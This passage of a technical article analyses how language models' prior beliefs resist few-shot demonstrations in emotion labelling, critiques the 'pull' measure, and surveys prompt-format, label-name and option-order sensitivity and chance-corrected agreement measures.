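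| Random labels from the dataset | Each message gets the whole label set of another message, chosen at random | joy, optimism |
| Random labels from coin flips | A coin toss for each emotion decides whether to include it | disgust, joy, love, sadness, surprise, trust |

If x is a message and y its set of labels, ordinary demonstrations come from the joint distribution p(x, y). Those in the second row come from p(x)p(y), so the messages and label sets are both realistic but independent of each other.

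Assigning each of the eleven emotions by coin flip produces odd data. The average message gets 5.5 emotions, half of all messages are labeled surprised, and a quarter are labeled with both joy and sadness. Label sets drawn from the dataset keep its usual frequencies and combinations, such as joy with optimism.

Chochlakis and colleagues based their main results on the second proxy because they considered it more realistic and its answers matched the dataset's labels better than those of the other two. Its answers were also more similar to the model's other predictions, but this is a questionable reason for choosing it. Pull is measured as the similarity between the proxy's answers and the few-shot answers, so choosing the proxy most similar to the model's other answers will tend to make pull look larger.

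### Calculating pull

Pull is the difference between two similarities:

pull = similarity(few-shot answers, proxy answers) − similarity(few-shot answers, dataset's labels)

The second similarity is the model's accuracy, measured with the Jaccard score or F1. Here is a calculation with the Jaccard score for three invented messages.

| Message | Few-shot answer | Proxy answer | Dataset's labels | Similarity to proxy | Similarity to labels |
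|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They picked me!! Starting Monday" | joy, surprise | joy, surprise | joy, optimism | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Two hours on hold, then they hung up" | anger | anger, disgust | anger, pessimism | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Another Sunday on my own" | sadness, pessimism | sadness | sadness, pessimism | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The pull is 0.67 − 0.61, or about 0.06. It is positive even though the correct demonstrations improved the third answer, because the first answer didn't change. So the pull can be positive even when the model learned something from the demonstrations.

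Pull also can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, because no similarity can exceed 1. A model that is right 95% of the time has a pull of at most 0.05, however strong its prior. Pull can be high only on tasks where the model's answers often differ from the dataset's.

### What the experiments found

The tests used the 886 English tweets in the development set of SemEval 2018, which covers eleven emotions, and a random sample of 800 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. The researchers merged the 27 emotions in GoEmotions into seven clusters: admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise.

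The researchers tested Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-3.5, all of which newer models have long since replaced. Each prompt contained 5, 15 or 25 demonstrations, usually chosen at random. They ran every setting three times at temperature 0, changing the demonstrations or their labels between runs.

Correct labels improved accuracy very little compared with random ones. GPT-3.5 did about as well with either, and Llama 2 70B gained less than the 13B version. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of correct labels because the baseline was the best random-label score across all numbers of demonstrations. For Llama 2 70B on GoEmotions, that baseline was a micro F1 of 0.342, with 25 demonstrations. Fifteen demonstrations with correct labels scored 0.341, about the same as the baseline but 13% higher than the 0.302 scored by fifteen with random labels. When both prompts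 had five demonstrations, correct labels raised the score by 2%, and when both had 25, they didn't raise it at all.

The models' few-shot answers were generally closer to the proxy than to the dataset's labels. The pull was very large for GPT-3.5 and larger for Llama 2 70B than for Llama 2 13B. It was sometimes negative, but only for the smaller models. Adding demonstrations did not generally make the answers less similar to the proxy. On the tweets, GPT-3.5's answers were still closer to its proxies than to the labels with 85 demonstrations, but Llama 2 13B did not show the same pattern in longer prompts.

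The language models also did much worse than Demux, a classifier built on BERT (a much smaller language model from 2018). On GoEmotions, Demux scored more than 50% higher. Chochlakis and colleagues suspected that the large models' priors were interfering with the task. However, Demux had a big advantage because it updated its weights on the dataset's training data, while the large models saw at most a few dozen demonstrations. Its success does show that the labels follow patterns a model can learn. Testing whether priors explain the gap would require training a classifier on the same 25 examples.

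The gap has lasted. Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested 15 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on emotions in dialogue. Their best prompts scored 73.3% on IEMOCAP, a set of conversations between actors, and 60.3% on MELD, which consists of lines from the television series *Friends*. Specialised systems reach 81% to 85% and 69% to 72%. (The scores are weighted F1, in which common emotions count for more.)

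Whether demonstrations helped depended heavily on the dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the score on IEMOCAP from 51.4% to 66.2% but lowered it on MELD from 57.8% to 51.8%. Diatlinko and colleagues think demonstrations help on IEMOCAP because it contains many similar utterances. The pull study's results on two datasets may therefore not generalise to others.

### The proxy contains evidence too

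The preferred proxy for the prior is already partly a posterior, because random-label prompts still contain real messages and real label sets, which carry information about the dataset. From 25 of them, a model can infer that the messages are tweets, that surprise is rare, that joy often comes with optimism, and how many emotions a typical message has.

Pull counts everything the proxy and the few-shot answers have in common as the influence of the prior. Suppose a model answers "joy, surprise" with no demonstrations. If demonstrations then show that the annotators rarely use "surprise", the model may answer "joy" whether the labels are paired correctly or at random. Those two matching answers count as evidence of pull, even though the demonstrations changed the model's answer. A high pull may therefore mean only that the pairing of messages with labels added little to what the model had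 already inferred from the label frequencies.

Diatlinko and colleagues provide some evidence about how much the source of random labels matters. In one test, they shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations in a prompt, which lowered scores by about 1.5 to 2.3%. In another, they gave each demonstration a random emotion, and scores fell by 15 to 21% on IEMOCAP and 7 to 9% on MELD. Both methods break the pairing between demonstrations and their correct labels, but shuffling keeps the label frequencies the same.

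Diatlinko and colleagues conclude that a coherent set of labels matters more than pairing each example with its correct label, but the way they chose demonstrations suggests a simpler explanation. For each query they retrieved the most similar examples from the training data, so an angry remark would tend to bring up other angry remarks. If four of the five retrieved examples are angry, shuffling their labels still leaves four "anger" labels in the prompt, and a model can get the right answer by repeating the most common label. The shuffled labels would then contain information about the individual query as well as the dataset.

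Retrieval also affects pull. When Chochlakis and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B 25 demonstrations similar to each GoEmotions comment, its micro F1 rose to 0.445, from 0.337 with randomly chosen ones. Its similarity to the proxy was also 0.445, so its pull was zero, compared with 0.184 with random demonstrations. The comparison isn't exact, because the proxy prompts used randomly chosen comments. A better proxy would have retrieved similar comments and given them random labels. Still, the result shows that the same model can have a substantial pull or none, depending on the demonstrations in its prompt. Retrieval did not have this effect on GPT-3.5, which remained closer to its proxies than to the dataset's labels on the tweets, even with 85 retrieved demonstrations.

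### Pull depends on repeatability

Another problem, which the original paper does not discuss, follows from the definition of pull. Two runs of the same model with different demonstrations will not give identical answers, even at temperature 0. The model's repeatability here means the similarity between two such runs.

Imagine a model that completely ignores which label belongs to which message. Its answers vary from prompt to prompt, but correct and random labels are all the same to it. A run with correct labels will then be as similar to a random-label run as it is to another run with correct labels. The first term in the definition of pull equals the repeatability, and

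pull = repeatability − accuracy

If this model's accuracy is 0.45 and its repeatability is 0.5, its pull is 0.05. A second model that also ignores the pairing and has the same accuracy, but a repeatability of 0.7, has a pull of 0.25. Both models predict entirely from their priors, yet the second model's pull is five times the first's.

Pull can be negative for a model that learns nothing. On a task with two equally common labels, a model might get 70% of the answers right in every run, with errors that fall on messages at random and independently each time. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the messages. The pull is then 0.58 − 0.70, or −0.12. The negative values for some of the smaller models could therefore mean that they learned from the demonstrations, or only that their answers were erratic.

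The appendix to the pull study gives enough figures to check this for Llama 2 70B on GoEmotions. The figures are micro F1 scores for randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Similarity to proxy | Accuracy | Pull | Repeatability | Repeatability − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.312 | 0.227 | 0.550 | 0.238 |
| 15 | 0.585 | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.594 | 0.253 |
| 25 | 0.521 | 0.337 | 0.184 | 0.562 | 0.225 |

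The measured pull is close to what a model that ignored the pairing would have. The difference is about 0.01 with 5 or 15 demonstrations and 0.04 with 25. The larger difference may mean that correct labels are starting to have an effect, but the similarities vary by about that much between runs.

These figures support the study's claim that correct pairing had very little influence on this model's answers, since runs with correct labels were almost as similar to random-label runs as to each other. They weaken another of its claims, because the size of the pull comes almost entirely from how repeatable and accurate the model is, and so adds nothing to that finding. Comparing pull across models is therefore risky, especially since Chochlakis and colleagues found that the proxies became more consistent as models got larger.

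A simple control would deal with this. Choose two sets of demonstrations, A and B, with no messages in common. Run the model on A with correct labels, on B with correct labels, and on B with random labels. Then calculate

effect of pairing = similarity(A correct, B correct) − similarity(A correct, B random)

The messages differ in both comparisons, so erratic answers lower both similarities. If the effect is zero, the model treats correct labels like random ones, and if it is positive, the correct labels influenced the answers. Repeating the calculation for many pairs of sets and for models of several sizes would show whether larger models use the labels less.

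Subtracting the similarity to the proxy from the repeatability in the table above gives rough values of 0.011, 0.009 and 0.041 for the effect. They are rough because some of the proxy runs probably used the same messages as the few-shot runs, which would make the two sets of runs look more alike. The appendix has similar figures for the other models, so anyone could compare the effect across model sizes without running new prompts.

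### Do larger models have a stronger pull?

Chochlakis and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to respond less to demonstrations and rely on their priors instead. Wei and colleagues had reported almost the opposite a year earlier. In their experiments, the largest models were the ones that followed flipped labels.

The emotion study provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because only the two Llama 2 models differ mainly in size. Gemma and OLMo are smaller, but they are also base models from other developers, while the Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5 had further training to act as chat assistants. That kind of training can matter as much as size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) confirmed the earlier PaLM result that instruction-tuned models struggle to follow flipped labels, and found that additional training on tasks with arbitrary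 symbols as labels restored much of this ability. Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for how much training from human feedback each model had received.

Both Llama 2 models are chat versions, so training does not explain the difference between them. The choice of model family does not explain the conflict with the flipped-label results either. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested base and chat models from the Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on five language tasks and found that wrong labels affected the larger models more, as in the earlier work.

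One possible explanation is the type of task. Reversing "positive" and "negative" is a single rule that changes every answer, so a few demonstrations are enough to reveal it. The habits of a group of emotion annotators don't follow a single rule. They may use "surprise" less than a model expects, "pessimism" more, and "trust" in ways that are hard to describe, and most demonstrations will give no evidence of any particular habit. A model could be very good at following a reversal and still learn little about the annotators from 25 messages.

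Krishna Kumar's results can be used to compare tasks for one model, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Krishna Kumar reports how often the model's answers after eight correct demonstrations matched its zero-shot answers. Subtracting the accuracy from this match rate gives a figure like pull, with zero-shot answers as the proxy for the model's prior beliefs.

| Task | Agreement with zero-shot answers | Accuracy | Difference in points |
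|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 84.7% | 66.8% | +17.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.8% | 92.5% | −2.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 66.7% | 74.8% | −8.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 81.5% | 93.7% | −12.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 64.8% | 77.6% | −12.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 70.0% | 85.6% | −15.6 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 43.6% | 64.6% | −21.0 |
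| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 34.9% | 78.4% | −43.5 |

Only hate speech has a positive value, and it is probably the task on which reasonable people disagree most. This fits the idea that pull is a feature of subjective tasks, although it is only one dataset. But the SST-2 result shows that pull is not the same as the strength of a prior. The model correctly kept nearly all its zero-shot answers on those reviews. Its accuracy was 92.5%, so its pull could not have exceeded 7.5 points. Part of the contrast between emotion and sentiment therefore arises because models are less accurate on emotion, which leaves more room for pull.

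Noise in the labels is another possible explanation, since the annotators of the emotion tweets often disagreed, and it is reasonable for a model to give inconsistent labels less weight. Wei and colleagues used cleaner data for at least one task, financial sentiment, where they kept only the sentences on which all annotators agreed. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested the noise explanation with the labels of individual annotators. They concluded that combining annotators' labels makes them harder to follow but does not account for the whole gap between prompted models and trained classifiers.

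Noise explains why demonstrations might have little effect on any model, but not so easily why they should have less effect on larger ones. The theory in Shi and colleagues even suggests the reverse. They analysed a very simple network that learns to predict a number y from an input x with many dimensions, where y depends on x through hidden weights that differ from task to task. They represented the size of the model by a rank r, which limits how many directions of the input it can use. After training on prompts with N examples each, the best network gives direction i the weight

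vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + Σλ) if i ≤ r, and vᵢ = 0 otherwise

Here λᵢ is the amount by which the inputs vary in direction i, with the largest first, and Σλ is the total over all directions. A small model uses only the few directions in which inputs vary most. A large model uses more of them, so it picks up finer patterns but also more of the noise in the labels. If real models behaved this way, inconsistent emotion labels would move larger models' answers further from those they give without the labels. However, the simple network has no beliefs about what a label such as "joy" means, so the theory can't describe a conflict between such beliefs and the demonstrations.

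The experiments also differ in what they measure. The flipped-label tests count how many answers follow a rule that contradicts the prior, whereas pull compares two similarities, one of which, similarity to the proxy, rises with repeatability. A larger model could therefore look more flexible in the flipped-label tests because it is better at following a reversed rule, and more rigid in the emotion study because its answers are more repeatable. In the emotion study, the models' accuracy differed little with size, so most of the increase in pull must have come from greater similarity to the proxy, which better repeatability alone could produce.

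The type of task probably explains why the large models learned so little from emotion demonstrations, and the measure may well explain why the effect seemed to grow with size. If so, the two sets of findings are compatible. But we could conclude that size makes a model's prior harder to shift on subjective tasks only if the control described above showed a smaller effect of pairing in larger models.

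### Later tests

The same group has continued to find a disadvantage for larger models. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) extended the work to prompts with worked reasoning. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) put the query among the demonstrations with a random label, and the larger models were usually worse at copying that label. The paper suggests that the relationship with size is U-shaped, because larger models get better at following instructions up to a point, and beyond it their priors become more influential. Copying a label from the prompt is a different skill from learning how annotators behave, so this is related evidence but not a replication.

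*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports the closest independent test, which used the labelling of toxic comments. It compared nine instruction-tuned models, from Mistral 7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 comments sampled from each dataset. The zero-shot prompt gave only the name of the task. Other prompts added the dataset's definition of toxicity, four demonstrations, or both. In some conditions, a program chose the demonstrations.

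Their main measure, the rescue rate, is the share of zero-shot errors that a fuller prompt corrects:

rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong in the zero-shot setting)

The average was 34.8%, so about two thirds of the errors remained, and errors that a model had made with high confidence were especially likely to remain. Unlike pull, this measure uses only cases where the model's first answer disagreed with the dataset, so the accuracy of a model's prior cannot hide its strength.

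The share of errors rescued still has to be compared with another figure. In a task with two labels, a model that answered the fuller prompt by tossing a coin would rescue half its errors without learning anything. Casanova and colleagues therefore also define a corruption rate, the share of correct answers that the fuller prompt makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 comments right in the zero-shot setting. If the fuller prompt rescues 34.8% of the 250 errors and corrupts 11.6% of the 750 correct answers, 87 answers become right and 87 become wrong, so the net gain is zero.

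Larger models corrected their errors somewhat more often than Llama 3.1 8B did, which differs from the results for emotion. The study also found that when the prompt included a definition from a different dataset, the models' predictions shifted consistently in line with it, with no drop in their reported confidence. A written definition can apparently move a model away from its own idea of toxicity, but it often does not correct the model's answers on comments it had misjudged.

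The number of demonstrations may be a more serious limitation than the age of the models. Most of the pull results come from prompts with 5 to 25 demonstrations. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) used far longer prompts to predict the properties of molecules, and hid varying amounts of the information that would let a model use what it already knew about chemistry. Hiding some of it often improved the predictions, which suggests that the models' existing beliefs were making them worse. This problem persisted with few demonstrations but mostly disappeared with 1,000. Molecular properties are measured, so the demonstrations are presumably much more consistent than emotion labels, and a subjective task might need even more of them.

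## Whether the prior stays the same when the prompt changes

Measuring a prior's pull assumes that a model has one prior for a task and that a proxy will give roughly the same estimate of it each time. Because the prior is about the task and exists before the model sees any demonstrations, it should not change with the choice of demonstrations or the wording of the instruction. Random labels carry no information about how the annotators work, so on average they should not change the model's answers.

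The messages in the prompt are a partial exception because they are evidence about the domain. Chochlakis and colleagues therefore tested the effects of new labels and new messages separately.

### The tests on emotion labels

Consistency was the average similarity between the answers from every pair of the three runs in each test.

| Test | Messages in the prompt | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
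| Ordinary few-shot | New for each run | Correct |
| New examples | New for each run | New random labels |
| New labels only | Same in every run | New random labels |
| Own answers | Same in every run | The model's answers from earlier random-label runs |

For example, the complaint about the cancelled train appears in every run of the new-labels test, perhaps labelled "joy, optimism" in one and "fear" in the next. For the own-answers test, the researchers first have the model label the complaint using a random-label prompt. If it answers "anger, disgust", they put the complaint into a new prompt with that label.

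The experiments gave no evidence that the proxies were more consistent than ordinary few-shot answers, and in many cases the proxies were less consistent. Keeping the messages the same increased consistency slightly. The appendix gives these micro F1 similarities between runs for Llama 2 70B on the Reddit comments.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary few-shot | New examples | New labels only | Own answers |
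|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.437 | 0.565 | 0.566 |
| 15 | 0.594 | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.724 |
| 25 | 0.562 | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.670 |

Three runs are too few to support fine distinctions. In a further set of new-examples runs in the appendix, which used messages from another part of the dataset, consistency was 0.647 with five demonstrations, rather than 0.437. The figures for the own-answers test are high partly because its prompts differed less from run to run, since a model's earlier answers resemble each other more than random labels do.

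Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the proxies are not true Bayesian priors. That seems fair, but the model's underlying prior could still be stable. A handful of random labels contains accidental patterns, so a model that learns from labels would give different answers between runs even if it started from the same prior every time.

The proxies were more consistent in larger models. The researchers take this as a sign that the proxies will eventually converge on the true priors, but that is a long extrapolation from a few models.

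### Grading a model against its own answers

The own-answers test also shows how well a model can follow a labelling scheme that matches its own earlier answers. When the researchers scored the new answers against the earlier ones instead of the dataset's labels, GPT-3.5's score almost doubled. They infer that language models could in principle do well at emotion recognition, and that the mismatch between their priors and the dataset lowers their scores. Extra demonstrations did not help the larger models in this test, presumably because they added no new information.

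However, this comparison changed both the labels in the prompt and the answers used for scoring. The appendix makes it possible to separate these changes for Llama 2 70B on the Reddit comments. The middle column below shows how the ordinary few-shot answers, from prompts with correct labels, score against the model's random-label answers.

| Demonstrations | Correct labels in prompt, scored against dataset | Correct labels in prompt, scored against earlier answers | Own answers in prompt, scored against earlier answers |
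|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| 15 | 0.341 | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.535 | 0.553 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the answer key. With 15 demonstrations, that change raised the score by 0.191, and putting the model's own answers in the prompt added only 0.036. With five demonstrations, adding those answers lowered the score, though by no more than the variation between runs. The test therefore confirms that this model stays close to its prior, but it gives little evidence of how well the model follows labels it agrees with. GPT-3.5's result may have the same explanation, since its ordinary few-shot answers were also much closer to its proxy than to the dataset.

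### How a prior can be strong and inconsistent

A prior can resist correct labels and yet change with random ones, as an example with beta distributions shows. Suppose one model's belief that a message expresses surprise is Beta(51, 49), and another's is Beta(7, 3). Ten contrary cases lower the first model's probability from 51% to 46% and the second's from 70% to 35%, so the first prior is much stronger. But if a new line break lowers each starting probability by two percentage points, only the first model changes its answer.

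In emotion labelling, the model has to decide on every emotion for every message, and some of those decisions will be close, so its answers have many chances to change between runs. They can vary a good deal and still be more similar to each other than to the dataset's labels, as Llama 2 70B's were.

### Formatting

Chochlakis and colleagues used a single prompt template, the best of those they tried, so their tests don't cover changes in format or wording. The standard study of formatting is by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of options. The demonstrations and their order stayed the same. They call the difference between the best and worst accuracy the spread:

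spread = max accuracy − min accuracy

Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. The spread persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The prompt's format can change which model scores higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B was at least two points ahead in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would be at least two points ahead in a different format. A finding about model size that was tested with only one template might therefore not hold with another.

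Spread is based on accuracy, which can stay the same while many answers change. If two formats are each 80% accurate but fail on different inputs, they disagree on 40% of the answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts how often a paraphrase turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, and the reverse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, paraphrasing changed the share of answers in each of three grades by less than three percentage points for every GPT model tested, but we can't tell from those shares alone how many individual answers changed.

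### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure that works on individual inputs and does not need correct labels. They had language models produce 30 versions of each task description and averaged the predictions for an input x over all Q versions:

p(y | x) = (1/Q) Σ p(y | x, promptᵢ)

Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its maximum for C classes:

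sensitivity(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

Suppose there are six classes, and the model labels a question "number" with 20 of the 30 versions of the prompt and "description" with the other ten. The entropy is 0.637 and the maximum is ln 6 = 1.792, so the sensitivity, which is their ratio, is 0.36. If the model gave the same label with all 30 versions, the sensitivity would be 0.

Their other measure, which they call consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ of the same true class instead of two prompts:

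consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

If the model labels a second question in the class "number" every time, its consistency with the first is 1 − ½(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.67. Low consistency means the model treats members of a class differently, so a single change to the prompt is unlikely to correct them all.

On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding one example per class lowered Llama 3 70B's average sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its F1 from 0.569 to 0.818. But low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a high F1. When the same model classified scientific abstracts by field, its sensitivity was 0.043 but its F1 was only 0.627.

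The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates. The dataset puts such questions, for example "When was the telephone invented?", in the class "number". When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates count as numbers, the average sensitivity of these ten fell from 0.61 to 0.21, so most of their instability came from doubt about the labelling convention. High sensitivity can therefore show where a prior is undecided and where demonstrations or a definition might have the most effect.

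A model that gives every input the same label has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, both perfect scores, so neither measure detects label bias.

### The names and order of the labels

A model can have a stable belief but split its probability among several names for the same answer. In an example from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), a person wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a whirlpool bath, a puddle, a cup and a coffee cup. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A.". In an emotion task, "happiness" could take probability from "joy". Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's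 probability by its probability without the question.

Competition between names doesn't always affect the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change which option wins if the total probability on unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options. With 60% on "joy", 30% on "anger" and 10% on everything else, "joy" stays ahead even if the whole 10% belongs to synonyms of "anger".

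One remedy is to score each option by its most probable paraphrase, as *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) does. This requires paraphrasing every option, because paraphrasing only the correct one gives it extra chances to rank first and inflates scores by 5 to 9 points.

Replacing label names with neutral ones can show whether a model relies on the name or on the definition beside it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) used written definitions to classify reports of political violence. Rewriting the definitions improved the score for the class "other" even when the labels were anonymous, so the name could not have caused the improvement. The score for "assassination" barely changed.

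The order of the options matters too, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed with 25 questions from the American Community Survey. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and measured each one's preference for the letter A. For a question with k options, shown in every order (or a large sample of orders), this is

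A-bias = P(model chooses A) − 1/k

Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A, and the bias was strongest in the smaller models. Reversing the options for a question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population. Averaging over different option orders made the base models' answers close to uniform. Without that step, readers could mistake the letter bias for knowledge or opinions about the population.

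On a two-option question, averaging over both option orders gives 50% for a model that always picks A, and also for a model that gives each option about 50% in either order. Comparing the results for each order distinguishes them, because the model that always picks A reverses its answer when the options are swapped.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the measured instability lies in how researchers read the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer letters. By that method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model read the full responses and judged whether they were correct,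 the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. This must be a slip, perhaps for 0.017, because 12 values that far apart can't have such a small standard deviation.)

The judge also made rankings steadier. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

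This seriously challenges the formatting results, since Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the options by probability. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports the challenge with 140,000 responses from four models, in which accuracy differences between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer.

Better scoring removes most of the swings in average accuracy, but human checks by Hua and colleagues show that many individual answers still depend on the template, especially for hard questions. People marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The responses were either all correct or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. These figures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter when the aim is to find out what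 a model believes.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models are generally less sensitive to changes in the prompt, with some large exceptions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that larger size, fine-tuning and demonstrations all reduce this sensitivity. Larger models were also more consistent in the emotion study. When Diatlinko and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations, emotion scores changed by about 1%, and reversing the order lowered them by up to 2.5%.

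*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. For 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were identical, and the average preference for the first option was just 2.1 points. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which in a later part of the test favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. A correction for order based on one type of question would have increased the bias on the other.

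*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on moral dilemmas phrased in different ways. When the models answered without reasoning first, three had inconsistency scores of 0.20 to 0.30, while the Claude and Gemini models had almost no inconsistency. Survey answers are still sensitive to the prompt's format. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

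Demonstrations can also introduce a format problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, with the standard few-shot prompts of a legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored above 87%. On one task, a simpler prompt without demonstrations raised GPT-5.4's score to 92.9%. In a study of priors, a drop like this could easily look as if the demonstrations had overridden what the model knew.

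Comparisons between models have to account for accuracy, as *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) shows with reworded mathematical theorems. Thomas and Thomas counted how often a model was right on every version of a theorem. A model that is right with probability p each time, independently, will be right on six out of six versions with probability p⁶. This predicts 80% for DeepSeek V3, which was 96.4% accurate, and 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 86% accurate. The actual figures were 82% and 50%, so most of the gap in consistency followed from the gap in accuracy.

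Thomas and Thomas therefore also looked at just the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. Rewording still changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9%.

### Agreement by chance

Two prompts can agree often just because both favour the same label. Suppose each labels 90% of messages "joy" and 10% "anger". If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the messages. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

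κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the agreement expected by chance is 82%, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The counts for 1,000 messages show why it is so low.

| | Second prompt: joy | Second prompt: anger |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt: joy | 825 | 75 |
| First prompt: anger | 75 | 25 |

Of the 100 messages that the model labels "anger" under the first prompt, it gives only 25 the same label under the second, where chance alone would give ten. If a model answers "joy" to everything under both prompts, raw agreement is perfect, but chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is undefined. The undefined value at least makes the problem visible, which raw agreement alone would not.

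Correcting for chance agreement makes a noticeable difference. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), answers to pairs of paraphrased prompts agreed 81% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two sets of answers, averaged 0.56.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction, making reliability look too low when one label is very common. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, for labels that three language models gave to arguments. Raw agreement was highest for the kinds of text where one label dominated, but high chance agreement lowered alpha there. According to the study, a low alpha alone should not be read as poor reliability, so it is best to report raw agreement and alpha together, along with how often each label occurs.

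The Jaccard and F1 similarities in the emotion study have no correction for chance. One way to add it is to compare each answer from one run with the other run's answer to a different message. The average similarity of these mismatched pairs estimates chance agreement and can serve as the chance term in the formula for kappa. This would show whether the larger models' proxies were really more consistent or just used common labels more often.

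### What to vary and what to hold fixed

A consistency test is easiest to interpret if it changes one thing at a time. The table lists comparisons for a labelling task.

| Change between runs | Keep the same | What a difference in answers shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Random variation |
| Separators, spacing, capitals | Wording, demonstrations and their order | Sensitivity to format |
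| Wording of the instruction | Meaning, format, demonstrations | Sensitivity to wording |
| Label names or their order | Definitions, inputs, demonstrations | Sensitivity to the label set |
| Random labels | Messages, their order, how often each label occurs | Response to accidental patterns |
| Messages in the demonstrations | Number, format, labelling method | Dependence on the choice of examples |
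| Meaning of the task | As much of the text as possible | Whether the model responds to the task at all |

Repeating an identical prompt gives a baseline for random variation but can't replace the other comparisons. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (2023), repeats at a low temperature had an alpha above 0.9, while pairs of differently worded instructions averaged 0.43. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 newer models the same medical dilemmas ten times each at temperature 1. In the typical case, 11 of the models gave the same recommendation every time, though doctors were often divided. That is good evidence of low random variation, but a new wording could still change the recommendation.

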